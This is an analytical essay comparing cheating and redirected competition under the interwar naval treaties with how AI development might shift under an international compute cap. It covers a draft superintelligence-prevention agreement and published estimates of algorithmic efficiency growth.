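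By the time the evidence was good, the treaties were also about to expire. Japan gave notice of withdrawal in December 1934, seven months before the *Mogami* entered service, and the *Gorizia* reached Gibraltar about four months before the treaties expired. The League of Nations had just lifted its sanctions on Italy over the invasion of Ethiopia, and Britain wanted better relations with Italy in the Mediterranean. The two countries signed an agreement on the region in January 1937. A public accusation of cheating would have made an agreement harder to reach, and Italy could have ignored the accusation until the limits lapsed.

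### Did the failure to enforce the limits matter?

Robin Ranger, a political scientist who wrote about arms control in the 1980s, blamed the democracies for failing to enforce compliance. The cruiser violations are good evidence for his view. Japan and Italy officially listed false tonnages for years, and nobody penalized them. A government that sees a small violation go unanswered may also expect a larger one to go unanswered.

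The U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency's study came to nearly the opposite conclusion, that the signatories of the naval treaties appeared to have honoured them and that even the agreements states broke most often did not suddenly upset the balance of power. The first judgement is wrong about the cruisers, and that error weakens the study's argument that inspection had little to do with compliance. The study found more violations of the Versailles treaty, which had inspectors, than of the naval treaties, which had none. Its explanation was that the victors had imposed Versailles on Germany, while the naval powers had negotiated freely. That is probably part of the answer, but inspectors also find violations that nobody would otherwise count.

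The study is more convincing on why proof alone would not have been enough. Allied inspectors in Germany found and reported violations, but they could not make the government correct them. The last resort was to occupy German territory. Britain in particular often thought this too drastic for the offence, so the Allies increasingly left the sanctions unused. A naval inspector who proved that the *Nachi* was overweight would have faced a similar problem, because the strongest response was to end a treaty that Britain and the United States wanted to keep.

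Suspicion also did harm. In the late 1920s and 1930s American officials came to believe that Japan was secretly fortifying its Pacific islands, which helped convince them that it would not honour any treaty. According to the study, Japanese records did not support this belief. Yet no one had challenged Japan's false cruiser weights when they went into the 1930 quota. Inspection could have corrected both the false weights and the apparently mistaken belief about the islands.

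Naval Gazing's *Interwar Naval Diplomacy* (2019) defends the treaties on different grounds, accepting that the cheating was extensive but arguing that the limits still restrained it. A "10,000-ton" cruiser that weighed 12,000 tons was a problem, but a 20,000-ton ship with 10-inch guns would have been worse. The comparison is sound in principle, though cost would probably have kept most cruisers well below 20,000 tons.

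Other writers see a different main weakness. Hall (1982), in *Britain, America and the Search for Comprehensive Naval Limitation 1927-1936*, concludes that the system was vulnerable because it did not cover every naval power or every kind of weapon. Costlow (2022), in *Five Arms Control Lessons for the 100th Anniversary*, is far more critical of the treaties, but none of his five lessons is about cheating. He argues that Britain and the United States rearmed too slowly when Japan turned hostile, partly because hopes of further agreements made legislators reluctant to pay for ships.

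Henry Stimson, who led the American delegation in 1930, blamed the lack of American building on Congress and the president, with the public behind them, rather than on the treaty, as Arms Control Wonk recounts. Under American plans in 1936, the navy would not reach even its permitted strength until 1942. For years, therefore, the United States could have answered Japan's extra tonnage by building ships it was already allowed, without proving a violation or leaving the treaty.

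Ranger's criticism is strongest for the London conference of 1930, when the powers fixed Japan's heavy cruiser quota partly by counting each Myōkō at 10,000 tons. If they had insisted on measuring one in dry dock, they would have learned that the figure was too low, and they could still have bargained over the quota. Britain had almost nothing left to enforce by the time it got firm proof of a violation from the *Gorizia*.

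## How much competition the treaties removed and how much they moved

The treaties stopped the battleship race, but navies put some of the money and steel they saved into cruisers, carriers and smaller ships. Based on most of the figures, they seem to have shifted less to these ships than they saved on battleships. Nobody can know the exact share, because it depends on how many battleships they would have built without the treaties.

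### A measure of redirection

Redirection is the extra effort that goes into less restricted types of ship, divided by the effort saved in the restricted type. Let A be a navy's yearly spending on less restricted ships under the treaty and B its spending on capital ships. Let A₀ and B₀ be what it would have spent on each without the treaty. Then redirection is

R = (A − A₀) ÷ (B₀ − B).

If R is 0, none of the money that the treaty stopped navies from spending on capital ships went into other ships. If R is 1, all of it did, and if R is above 1, the treaty made the rivalry more expensive. The same formula works with tons instead of money.

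Governments often published only their total spending on new ships, but this is enough to set an upper limit on R. Let T be the total with the treaty and T₀ the total without it. Let c be the money the navy would have spent on smaller ships anyway, plus whatever it still spent on capital ships. The formula then becomes

R = (T − c) ÷ (T₀ − c).

If the treaty lowered total spending, R is highest when c is zero, so it cannot be more than T ÷ T₀.

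### What happened to the money

Japan's figures are the easiest to interpret. According to a British parliamentary answer in Hansard, *New Construction British Empire and Japan*, Japan voted 273 million yen for new ships in 1921–22. By 1924–25 the vote had fallen to 88 million, and stayed close to that for the rest of the decade. If Japan would otherwise have kept spending at the 1921–22 rate, R was at most 88 ÷ 273, or 32 per cent.

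That limit is too high in one way, because Japan would have built some smaller ships without a treaty. Japan laid down 54 destroyers and 45 submarines between the Armistice and April 1925, according to Hansard, and roughly half of them predated the treaty.

But the limit also assumes that Japan could have gone on spending at the 1921–22 rate, which is doubtful. The historian John H. Maurer writes in The National Interest's *The Washington Conference 100 Years Later* that Japan's naval budget had grown more than fivefold since 1915 and took almost a third of the national budget. The navy wanted eight new battleships and eight battle cruisers. Its own minister, Katō Tomosaburō, said there was "no chance of building an eight-eight fleet", as Costlow quotes him. If Japan would have cut its spending anyway, the treaty saved less and R was higher:

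| Yearly spending on new ships without a treaty | R if c is zero | R if c is 40 million yen |
|---|---|---|
| 273 million yen | 32% | 21% |
| 200 million yen | 44% | 30% |
| 150 million yen | 59% | 44% |
| 100 million yen | 88% | 80% |

The 40 million yen is only an illustration. For Japan, a share between a fifth and a half seems most likely.

Britain is harder to judge because it was building very little when the treaty was signed. It spent £5.0 million on new ships in 1921, £3.7 million in 1922 and £11.2 million in 1927, the peak year. From 1923 to 1930 it spent about £26 million more than it would have at the 1921 rate, although part of this paid for the two battleships that the treaty allowed.

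GlobalSecurity's *British Naval Policy* reports that Britain had planned four capital ships for 1921 and four more after them. The United States had already spent an average of $22 million, or about £4.5 million, on each of the 15 unfinished ships that Hughes offered to scrap. At that price, eight British ships would have cost £36 million, which would put R at 73 per cent or less. Finished ships would have cost more, so R would have been lower. But if Britain had stopped after four ships, R could have been close to or above 1.

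Some of the extra British spending also replaced worn-out ships. Hansard's *New Construction* lists 770,750 tons of British cruisers in August 1914 and 327,111 in December 1929. The two figures use different measures of displacement, but that difference is far too small to explain the fall. Britain would have needed new cruisers in the 1920s with or without a treaty.

Total naval budgets cover crews, fuel and dockyards as well as new ships. These figures from Hansard (1931) are in millions of each country's own currency:

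| Country | 1921–22 | 1925–26 | 1930–31 | Change over the period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain (pounds) | 76.0 | 60.0 | 52.4 | −31% |
| United States (dollars) | 500.2 | 317.5 | 401.0 | −20% |
| Japan (yen) | 483.6 | 229.0 | 262.9 | −46% |
| France (francs) | 743 in 1922–23 | 1,345 | 3,140 | +323% |
| Italy (lire) | 784 in 1922–23 | 1,081 | 1,576 | +101% |

According to the answer, the countries' estimates were not comparable. The figures are also not adjusted for price changes. The franc lost much of its value in the 1920s, so France's real increase was much smaller. Even so, the three navies with the largest battleship programmes spent less, while the two that gave up least spent more.

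Over the nine years after 1921–22, Japan spent about 1.9 billion yen less on its navy than it would have at the 1921–22 rate, a reduction equal to about four years of the old budget. The treaty accounts for only part of this reduction, because the economy was shrinking and every government wanted to cut spending.

### What happened to the tonnage

The tonnage figures allow a comparison of the three leading navies. The 1930 heavy cruiser quotas are a convenient measure of the treaty cruisers each navy had built or planned, although several of the American ships were still years from completion. The capital ship figures come from Arms Control Wonk.

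| Country | Capital ships given up, in tons | Heavy cruiser quota of 1930, in tons | Cruisers as a share of capital ships |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 771,000 | 180,000 | 23% |
| Britain | 591,000 | 146,800 | 25% |
| Japan | 415,000 | 108,400 | 26% |

For each of the three navies, the tonnage of new heavy cruisers equalled about a quarter of the capital ship tonnage it gave up. This overstates how much tonnage the treaties moved into cruisers, because the navies, especially the American one, would have built some of them anyway. But the capital ship figures include old ships that were close to being scrapped, and counting only new capital ships would raise all three percentages.

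The table also leaves out smaller ships, which mattered most in Japan. By May 1924, according to Papers Past, Japan had begun or ordered 24 destroyers and 22 submarines since the conference, totalling about 59,000 tons. It had also begun three light cruisers of about 14,000 tons in total. Adding these ships raises Japan's share to 44 per cent, and counting its later destroyers would raise it further.

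All these estimates depend on assumptions about what would have happened without a treaty. Money and tonnage also miss some kinds of redirection. The Type 93 torpedo used no treaty tonnage and cost little compared with a ship, but it greatly increased the power of Japan's cruisers. R measures how much effort moved, so it doesn't show when a small, well-placed effort mattered more than a large one.

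### Whom redirection favoured

Japan gained the most in the 1920s. Its fleet went from 60 per cent of the American fleet's total tonnage in November 1918 to 67 per cent by January 1930, according to figures in Hansard's *Naval Armaments*. By December 1929 Japan had more than twice as much cruiser tonnage as the United States. The historian Sadao Asada, whom Costlow quotes, writes that the Japanese navy intended its heavy cruisers as "substitutes" for battleships.

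Japan's lead did not come from the treaty, which allowed the United States to build as many cruisers as it liked. The United States also had far more money than Japan. Major Jon Hoffman, who taught history at the US Naval Academy, blames Congress and President Herbert Hoover. From 1923 to 1932 Congress authorised fewer ships than the treaties allowed, and it voted no construction money for 1932 and 1933.

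A footnote in Hansard's *Naval Armaments* from November 1931 lists a small programme before Congress, including a carrier and a flying-deck cruiser, so Hoffman goes too far in adding that Hoover never asked for any new ships.

Other delays had different causes. In November 1931 the United States had eight authorised but unfunded cruisers, and the 1930 treaty let it start only three of them before 1937. The U.S. Naval Institute's *Naval Race* (1938) reports that the Navy Department also held back some ships because shipyards were busy or it preferred to spread the work out.

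The next table compares the treaty limits for the end of 1936 with the US Navy's count of the fleets in July 1937, as given in the newspaper report *The Leading Navies* (1937).

| Country | Allowed, in tons | Actual, in tons | Actual as a share of allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | 1,151,450 | 1,216,398 | 106% |
| United States | 1,139,200 | 1,083,330 | 95% |
| Japan | 714,120 | 745,604 | 104% |

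The treaties allowed Japan 63 per cent of the American total, but it had 69 per cent. That figure probably understates Japan's relative strength, because Japan declared too low a weight for many of its cruisers and the American total probably included many old destroyers. The average American ship displaced only about 3,300 tons, compared with 4,300 for a British one.

By then the Americans were catching up. They had 87 ships under construction, while the report listed fewer than 25 for Japan, which no longer had to disclose its plans.

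France also benefited, because it had refused the total limits of 1930. In June 1935 it had 83 submarines built or under construction, compared with 58 for Japan and 43 for Britain, according to Hansard (1935). In general, redirection favoured countries that were willing to keep paying for ships over those that treated the treaty as a reason to stop building.

### Would the navies have stopped anyway?

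Historians disagree about how much credit the treaties deserve for the savings. *The Challenge of Tripolar Arms Competition* (Maurer and Maurer, 2023) calls the 1922 agreement a breakthrough. The three leading powers scrapped or cancelled 66 capital ships. Takahashi Korekiyo, the Japanese prime minister, told parliament that Japan could now cut military spending and "have a little surplus for the future."

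Costlow argues that the governments had already decided to cut their navies and that the treaty only made those decisions formal. In 1919 Britain told its armed forces to assume in their planning that there would be no great war for ten years. Congress was cutting the American navy, and Katō was looking for a chance to drop his own building plan.

This is right about what the governments wanted, but it does not show that each would have stopped alone. Before the conference, President Warren Harding felt "very strongly" about completing six battle cruisers, according to Senator Henry Cabot Lodge, quoted in The National Interest. David Lloyd George, the British prime minister, told colleagues that whether to compete with America might be the biggest decision since 1914. Japanese naval officials warned Katō that much keener competition would follow if the conference failed. Each government wanted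 to save money but feared falling behind, and the treaty gave each a reason to expect the others to stop too.

Costlow also argues that the treaty shifted the competition into cruisers. This is hard to reconcile with his claim that it only confirmed cuts already decided. If governments would have cancelled their battleships anyway, the treaty freed little money for cruisers. It could still have made cruisers larger by setting a common maximum size, but it would account for less of the spending on them.

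The evidence that the treaties improved relations is mixed. Hall writes that relations between Britain and the United States reached a low point in 1927, after the Geneva conference failed. The two countries were now quarrelling about cruisers instead of battleships, and relations recovered when they settled that dispute in 1930.

Japanese governments of the 1920s mostly cooperated with Britain and the United States. But according to Costlow, Japan's official defence policy began to treat war with the United States as inevitable around the time of the Washington conference. Asada considers this ironic, because the treaty had just left both navies too weak to attack across the Pacific.

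In *Sunken Treaties*, Goldman (1994) distinguishes agreements that combine arms limits with a settlement of political disputes from those that set only technical limits. The Washington treaty was of the first kind, because the same conference also produced agreements on China and on consultation in a crisis, and replaced the Anglo-Japanese alliance. The Geneva conference tried to divide cruiser tonnage without a wider settlement and failed. Three years later the London conference agreed on much the same technical questions, so a political settlement was helpful but not always necessary.

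The naval historian John Jordan does not think the 1922 treaty was disastrous for any of the countries, according to StrategyPage's *Book Review* of his *Warships After Washington*. Budgets from the 1920s support this view. Japan had the lowest ratio of the three leading navies, but it made the largest percentage cut in spending and improved its position in cruisers.

### Huntington's case for qualitative races

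If limits mostly move competition, it matters whether the new competition is safer than the old. The political scientist Huntington (1958) argued in *Arms Races* that it often is. He defined an arms race as a competitive peacetime increase in weapons by two states, caused by conflicting aims or mutual fear. In a quantitative race each side builds more of the same weapons, and in a qualitative race each replaces its weapons with better ones.

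Huntington thought quantitative races were more likely than qualitative ones to end in war. They take a growing share of a country's money and manpower, so governments stir up hostility to win public support, and eventually war may seem no worse than continuing the race. They also tend to leave one side clearly ahead. In a qualitative race, each new weapon gives both sides a fresh start, and neither keeps its lead for long. A qualitative race may not even raise spending. British naval spending fell from £35.5 million in 1903–04 to £32.2 million in 1908–09, even though Britain introduced the much more powerful battleship *Dreadnought* in those years.

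Samuel Huntington concluded that limits on numbers are good for peace because they push rivals to compete in quality, while limits on quality push them to compete in numbers. The cruiser rules partly fit this pattern. The 1922 treaty limited only the size and guns of each cruiser, and Britain and the United States then quarrelled about how many to build. After the 1930 treaty limited total tonnage, Japan and the United States put fifteen guns on their new light cruisers. But designers had already worked hard on quality in the 1920s, so the 1930 treaty only increased the emphasis on it.

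Huntington listed 13 arms races since 1840. When the Federation of American Scientists reprinted his essay in 1987, its editor drew on the scholar Charles Fairbanks and others to classify them as quantitative, qualitative or mixed. Four of the six purely quantitative races ended in war, as did one of the five mixed races. The only qualitative race that had finished by then ended peacefully.

This is weak evidence, because three of the four wars that followed quantitative races were parts of the Second World War. The expectation of war may also have caused the quantitative races. As the editor pointed out, a government that expects to fight soon needs more of the weapons it already has, while one that expects peace can wait for better ones.

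The editor classed the 1934–1941 race between the United States and Japan as quantitative, which is doubtful. Japan knew it could not match American numbers, so it put great effort into better weapons. These included the Type 93 torpedo and the *Yamato*, a battleship begun in 1937 that was about twice as large as the 1922 treaty allowed. Huntington himself observed that new technology tends to help the weaker side at first. But he expected rivals to match each other's inventions quickly, whereas Japan kept the Type 93 secret for years.

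Another part of his theory fits the Pacific better. He thought war was especially likely when a country let a rival gain ground and then tried late to catch up. The United States built slowly until the mid-1930s, then began building a fleet that Japan could not match. In September 1941, three months before Japan attacked, a Japanese government document quoted by Costlow predicted that the American navy would be stronger than Japan's after the autumn of 1942.

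Glaser, in *When Are Arms Races Dangerous?*, instead asks whether building up arms is a country's best way to protect itself, whatever kind of race follows. By this test, Japan's decision to leave the treaties was a serious mistake. It freed the United States to use its much larger industry, an outcome Katō had given up battleships in 1922 to avoid.

### How the system ended

The Japanese navy had disliked the ratio from the start. When Japan accepted 60 per cent in December 1921, Admiral Katō Hiroharu (also known as Katō Kanji) reportedly shouted in tears that war with America had begun. The navy's officers split into supporters of the treaty, who thought Japan could not afford a race, and opponents, who wanted a larger fleet.

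The dispute became a constitutional crisis in 1930. Prime Minister Hamaguchi Osachi wanted good relations abroad and lower spending at home, so he needed a treaty. In November 1929 his cabinet decided to demand 70 per cent of American strength, both in heavy cruisers and in the smaller ships overall. When the cabinet accepted 60 per cent in heavy cruisers, Katō, by then chief of the naval staff, objected.

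Under the Japanese constitution, the emperor commanded the armed forces. The navy claimed that the cabinet had violated this right of supreme command by signing a treaty against the advice of the emperor's chief of staff. If the navy was right, no elected government could limit the fleet without its consent. According to the National Diet Library, the opposition party Seiyūkai and right-wing groups joined the attack. The public supported Hamaguchi, as did Saionji Kinmochi, the last of the elder statesmen who advised the emperor. Hamaguchi won in parliament, made the Privy Council consider the treaty, and ratified it on 2 October 1930.

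His victory did not last. In 1931 the Japanese army seized Manchuria, in north-eastern China, and the civilian politicians lost influence. Many of the treaty's supporters in the navy retired in 1933 and 1934. On 29 December 1934 Japan gave notice that it would leave the Washington treaty. Takahashi, now finance minister, still opposed large increases in military spending, and rebel soldiers murdered him in February 1936.

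In February 1938, Britain, France and the United States tried once more to find out what Japan was building. Press Association's *Strong Cruisers* reported that they sent Tokyo separate but similar notes asking for an assurance that Japan would not build battleships above 35,000 tons. If Japan refused, Britain would use the escalator clause of the 1936 treaty to build larger battleships and cruisers.

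American officials suspected that Japan planned one or two battleships of 43,000 tons, but they were more worried about a rumoured class of large cruisers. Their own battleships had to fit through the Panama Canal, which they thought limited a useful ship to about 40,000 tons. They had badly underestimated the *Yamato*, which Hoffman puts at 72,000 tons.

A Japanese Admiralty official rejected the request, saying that such an assurance would be a step back toward "the yoke of the ratio system". The notes had not mentioned a ratio, and the 1936 treaty did not contain one.

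### What did most to end it

The shift of competition into other types of ships was the least important direct cause of the treaty system's collapse. It annoyed Britain and the United States most, and neither left the system. Japan benefited from it. By 1930 the three navies had also agreed on total limits for those ships, which showed they could deal with the problem.

Japanese resentment of the ratio mattered more. It shaped the crisis of 1930 and still influenced Japan's reply to a question about tonnage in 1938. But Japanese governments accepted an inferior ratio in the treaties of 1922 and 1930, overcoming the navy's objections both times. Huntington argues that the inequality did not destroy the agreement by itself, but became unacceptable when different people took control of Japan in the early 1930s.

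The treaties probably ended mainly because Japanese leaders wanted to expand in China. Japanese naval planners had long seen their fleet as a way to keep the United States away while Japan pursued its aims on the Asian mainland. Japan could accept 60 per cent of American naval strength while its government cooperated with the Western powers in China, but not once it expected the United States to oppose its conquests.

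A good argument against this ranking is that a government that cared only about China might have kept the treaty, which already helped Japan there by limiting the American fleet and banning new American bases in the western Pacific. Maurer and Maurer suggest that Japan's leaders gave up these advantages because they no longer believed Americans would pay for a large navy, and years of slow American building had encouraged that belief. Resentment also made them more willing to take the risk.

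Redirection also contributed indirectly. The powers met in London in 1930 because the 1922 treaty had not limited cruiser numbers and competition had shifted to cruisers. Japan had to accept a second unequal ratio at that conference, and the fight over ratifying it turned many more naval officers against the treaties. If the delegates had adopted Hughes's proposed limits on smaller ships in 1921, Japan would have gone through that fight only once, when treaty supporters were strongest.

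## Where AI competition could move under a compute cap

Developers train an AI model by adjusting its parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output, until it performs well on a large body of data. This takes enormous amounts of arithmetic. A compute cap would limit that arithmetic, as the naval treaties limited tonnage, but developers could still look for ways to get more capability from each operation.

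### What a compute cap would limit

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Researchers count it in floating-point operations, or FLOP, and measure chip speed in FLOP per second. Inference compute is the compute a trained model uses when it runs. It varies widely because "reasoning" models write long chains of intermediate steps before they answer.

A compute cap limits training compute but not algorithmic efficiency, which is the capability a developer gets from a given amount of training compute. Researchers usually measure efficiency gains by how much less compute a later model needs to match an earlier one. In *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, Hernandez and Brown (2020) found that by 2019 a developer could match AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, with 44 times less compute. Multiplying training compute by the efficiency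 gain gives effective compute, so a run of 10²⁴ FLOP with a tenfold gain is equivalent to 10²⁵ FLOP with the old methods.

A cap can apply to each training run or to the hardware a country or company may hold. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) notes that an agreement can therefore set its threshold in total FLOP or in FLOP per second. The naval treaties similarly had both per-ship and total limits.

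A per-run cap alone does not limit the number of training runs. Sixteen H100s, a widely used Nvidia AI chip, running at half their top speed for 8-bit arithmetic would take about two years to perform 10²⁴ FLOP. A data centre with 100,000 H100s running at the same speed would take less than three hours, so under a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP per run it could train eight models a day, each at the maximum.

A hardware cap alone still allows very large training runs, because a patient developer can put every chip into one run and keep it going for a long time. But it limits experiments and inference as well as training, since all three use the same chips. A developer who used more chips to run models would have fewer left to train the next one.

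### The draft agreement of November 2025

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), contains a complete draft treaty with a cap on training. MIRI argues that AI far smarter than humans could cause human extinction. Under the draft, the United States and China would lead a coalition to stop anyone from building such AI.

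Article IV sets different rules for runs of different sizes:

| Activity | Level | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Training run | Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned |
| Post-training run | Above 10²³ FLOP | Banned |
| Training run | Above 10²² FLOP | Needs a report in advance and written approval from American and Chinese inspectors |
| Training run | Below 10²² FLOP | No oversight |

Post-training is any training after a model's main first stage. The draft also counts all further training of models that predate the agreement as post-training. The coalition's technical body could exempt safe uses, such as self-driving vehicles and medical technology, even above 10²⁴ FLOP.

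Article V would require anyone with a cluster of chips more powerful than 16 H100s to keep it in a declared facility, open to monitoring. This limits where the chips are, but not how many a country owns. Article VI lets the coalition's governing council restrict yearly chip production but doesn't require it to, so the draft has a firm cap on each run but only an optional one on hardware growth.

The ban would have stopped work that was already routine. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model released in December 2024, took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, and the drafters counted between 50 and 100 models above 10²⁴ FLOP by mid-2025. They cite the 1922 treaty as a precedent for setting limits below existing levels. That treaty made navies scrap their excess ships, but the draft lets people keep running the excess models. Developers have published many of these models for anyone to download, so nobody could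 recall them all.

### Routes a cap could leave open

**Better algorithms** would let a developer get more from each permitted operation. The largest known example is the transformer, the design behind most current language models, which replaced an older type called the LSTM. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) trained small models of both kinds for *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* and found that an LSTM needed 29 times as much compute as a transformer to reach a fairly high level of accuracy.

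Most other improvements they tested increased efficiency by less than a factor of two each, and the gains overlapped. At small scale, multiplying the separate gains, including the gain from switching to transformers, predicted a 21.7-fold total, but the combined improvements yielded only 7.9-fold. The draft tries to prevent such gains by restricting research into more efficient training. Above 10²² FLOP, developers could use only methods on an approved list.

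**Better data** can have the same effect, because a model learns more from carefully chosen text than from raw web pages. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, an essay from a group that tracks AI trends, suggests that better data may explain most of the efficiency gains usually credited to algorithms. Direct measurements show smaller gains. Gundlach and colleagues cite a large comparison of datasets in which most older web collections were within a factor of three of one another, although the comparison's creators claimed a tenfold gain for their own dataset.

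The draft covers methods of selecting and generating data, and inspectors could see all the data for a training run above 10²² FLOP. The draft is less clear on whether a company could still pay experts to write better examples for an approved method.

**Training on the outputs of stronger models**, known as distillation, lets a developer copy some of their ability with much less compute. The Epoch AI essay gives an early example, DistilBERT, which kept 97 per cent of a larger model's capabilities with 3 per cent of the compute. If the same ratio held for modern models, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP could nearly match a model trained with about 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP. DistilBERT was a small language model, so this calculation is only an illustration.

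Article IV limits the size of a distillation run, and the approved list could exclude the method. But strong models would stay in use and could act as teachers. The gains from distilling them would eventually run out, since the cap would prevent anyone from training a much larger teacher.

**More inference compute** lets a developer improve a model's answers without a larger training run. Gundlach and colleagues quote a 2025 estimate that the shift to reasoning models was worth about a tenfold increase in compute for pre-training, the main first stage of training. A tenfold gain would still leave a 50-fold gap with a training run 500 times larger. Reasoning models also cost more to run.

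Inference is the largest gap in the draft agreement. Existing models could run on declared chips with no limit on total inference compute, and the definition of restricted training methods excludes techniques, such as prompting, that do not change a model's parameters. Developers would still need post-training to teach an older model to reason at length, and the draft caps that training at 10²³ FLOP. Scher and colleagues concede that the growing use of inference compute may weaken an agreement built around training.

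**Specialised hardware** would help less with training under this cap, because a better chip performs the permitted operations faster but does not increase the number permitted. Lower-precision arithmetic, which chips can run faster, would not allow more operations either, because the draft counts each one in full regardless of precision. Better chips would mainly make inference and experiments cheaper.

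Gundlach and colleagues estimate that Moore's law, the regular doubling of transistors on a chip, yields a 32-fold improvement in ten years, or about 1.4 times a year. Chips designed only for AI may improve faster. The draft would restrict research into better AI chips, and it measures clusters by performance, so a few fast chips would count as much as many slow ones with the same total performance.

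### How long efficiency gains would take to cancel a cap

Suppose the largest run before an agreement used 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, 500 times the draft's limit. If efficiency improves by a factor of g every year, a run at the cap matches the old one after t years, when gᵗ = 500. That gives

t = ln 500 ÷ ln g.

Published estimates of g include 3, 6, 16 and 60 times a year. The estimate of 3 comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models*, a 2024 paper led by Anson Ho. Gundlach and colleagues report that estimate as 2.83. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) gives 6. The estimates of 16 and 60 come from MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), a blog post published a month after the draft agreement.

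| Yearly gain | Source | What the estimate covers | Years to close a 500-fold gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | The 2024 paper | Pre-training of language models, 2012–2023 | 5.7 |
| 6 | Ho and colleagues | The most capable models, leaving out distilled ones | 3.5 |
| 16 | MIRI, median | The cheapest model at each capability level, 2023–2025 | 2.2 |
| 60 | MIRI, weighted average | The same | 1.5 |

The yearly rate of efficiency growth matters much more than the exact size of the gap. Making the cap ten times stricter would add 2.1 years if efficiency triples each year, but less than seven months if it grows 60-fold a year.

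All of these rates are very uncertain. Ho and colleagues give a range from a factor of 1 to a factor of 50 a year. At 1 the gap would never close, and at 50 it would close in 1.6 years. The MIRI post's overall judgement, after weighing other evidence, is a factor of 20 a year, with an 80 per cent chance that the true figure is between 2 and 200. The gap would close in nine years at 2 and in fourteen months at 200. The Epoch AI essay's guess is a factor of 10 a year, which would close the gap in 2.7 years.

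### Why the estimates differ

The estimates measure different things. The 2024 paper covers only pre-training, mostly from the period before developers put much effort into post-training. The MIRI post covers more recent models and includes the gains from post-training.

They also measure different things. Ho and colleagues estimated how much better methods had improved the most capable models, while the MIRI post measures how quickly others can match an existing result with less compute. Catching up is usually easier, partly because followers can learn from the leader's model, so Ho and colleagues excluded distilled models and the post included them.

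For their main estimate, Ho and colleagues combined scores from 38 tests into a single capability score, C, and assumed that

C = k × ln(training compute) + b,

where k shows how much extra compute helps and b reflects the quality of the methods. They estimated k from three families of Meta's Llama models, because models in one family share the same methods and differ mainly in compute. The average was 0.168. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a given score fell by a factor of e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168), or about 6.

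The result depends heavily on k, which Ho and colleagues estimated from only twelve Llama models. The Llama 2 family alone would have given a rate of 4× a year, and Llama 3.1 would have given 20×. The researchers could not explain why Llama 3.1 was so different.

The post *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* uses a simpler method. For each of several scores on a general AI index, it finds the models that set a new record for reaching that score with the least compute, and fits a line through them. The slopes imply that the compute needed fell by a factor of about 2 to 30,000 a year, depending on the score. The median factor was 16, and an average with weights chosen by the author was 57, which the post rounds to 60. The median is the safer figure because a few extreme slopes can strongly affect an average.

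Commenters objected to the spread and to the influence of a few models that used unusually large amounts of compute. When the author left out two of these, Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, the average fell to 44 and the median stayed at 16. One critic, who still considered the method unreliable, made a forecast for the following year that implied a roughly 13-fold gain at one capability level, compared with 20-fold in the author's forecast.

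Inference compute also inflates the post's figures, because the post scores reasoning models at their highest effort but counts only their training compute. In one comparison, a newer Chinese model, Qwen3-30B, beat the older Qwen2.5-72B with about a tenth of the training compute. But the newer model cost more to run on the tests because it wrote much longer answers. Part of the apparent gain in training efficiency therefore came from a shift to inference.

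*Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2022) found that Hernandez and Brown's estimated rate of algorithmic progress could vary about tenfold depending on whether the target accuracy was easy or difficult to reach.

### Would the gains continue under a cap?

All four rates come from years when developers were also using much more compute. If better methods work best at large scale, some of the measured gains came from the growth in compute and would stop if that growth stopped.

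Gundlach and colleagues found that the transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew with compute, from 7.9 times at an easy target to 29 times at a harder one. By extending these trends to the scale of 2023, they accounted for a 3,360-fold efficiency gain since 2012. The switch to transformers and a better balance between model size and the amount of data made up 88 per cent of that gain, measured logarithmically, and both changes improve efficiency more at larger scale.

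Growing compute can therefore look like steady invention. If a developer uses the same modern design every year but trains it with more compute, its efficiency appears to rise by about 63 per cent a year relative to an LSTM, because the LSTM falls further behind at larger scales. Its efficiency does not rise at all relative to an ordinary transformer. Under a fixed compute cap, the apparent gain over the LSTM would stop too.

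Their reconstruction implies an average gain of 2.1 times a year. If a cap removed 88 per cent of that on a logarithmic scale, the gain would fall to about 9 per cent a year, and closing a 500-fold gap would take roughly 70 years. This is an extreme case. Someone had to invent the transformer, and another invention as good would bring a large gain at once, even at 10²⁴ FLOP, which is far more compute than Gundlach and colleagues assume for a typical notable model of 2023.

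The largest transformer in the experiments also had only 29 million parameters, while leading models have hundreds of billions or more. Epoch AI objects that the conclusions depend on extrapolating the results by about five orders of magnitude. It also points out that capabilities recently kept improving for a year with little growth in training compute, which better data explains more easily than scale does.

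Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* also argues that some methods need scale. It estimates a 10- to 50-fold gain from the transformer at large scale, while multi-query attention brought no gain in training. It discusses DeepSeek-V3 as a real test of whether capabilities can advance without more compute.

Ho and colleagues offer a middle estimate. They expect capability to rise by about 0.3 units a year if training compute is held constant, a little over half the recent rate of 0.55 for the most capable models. At 0.3 units a year, an improvement as large as the one from GPT-4.5 to GPT-5, about 0.56 units, would take nearly two years. But they assumed that gains do not depend on scale, because they had too little data to test this.

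Progress would most likely start fast and then slow. Developers could first learn from existing models above the cap, which might briefly produce gains like those in the MIRI post. After that, they would depend on new ideas that work at the permitted scale. The rates of 16 and 60 therefore probably overstate how quickly a 500-fold gap would close, and even 3 and 6 could be too high if most gains need growing compute.

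### Two rivals under equal caps

Equal caps would not keep rivals equal. If one improves its efficiency by a factor of a each year and the other by b, and they start level, then after t years their effective compute differs by

(a ÷ b)ᵗ.

If two countries start with equal effective compute, and one increases it sixfold each year while the other increases it fivefold, the first will lead by 5 to 3 in under three years. That was the American lead over Japan in the 1922 battleship ratio. If the yearly increases were sixfold and threefold, the leader would have eight times as much effective compute as its rival after three years.

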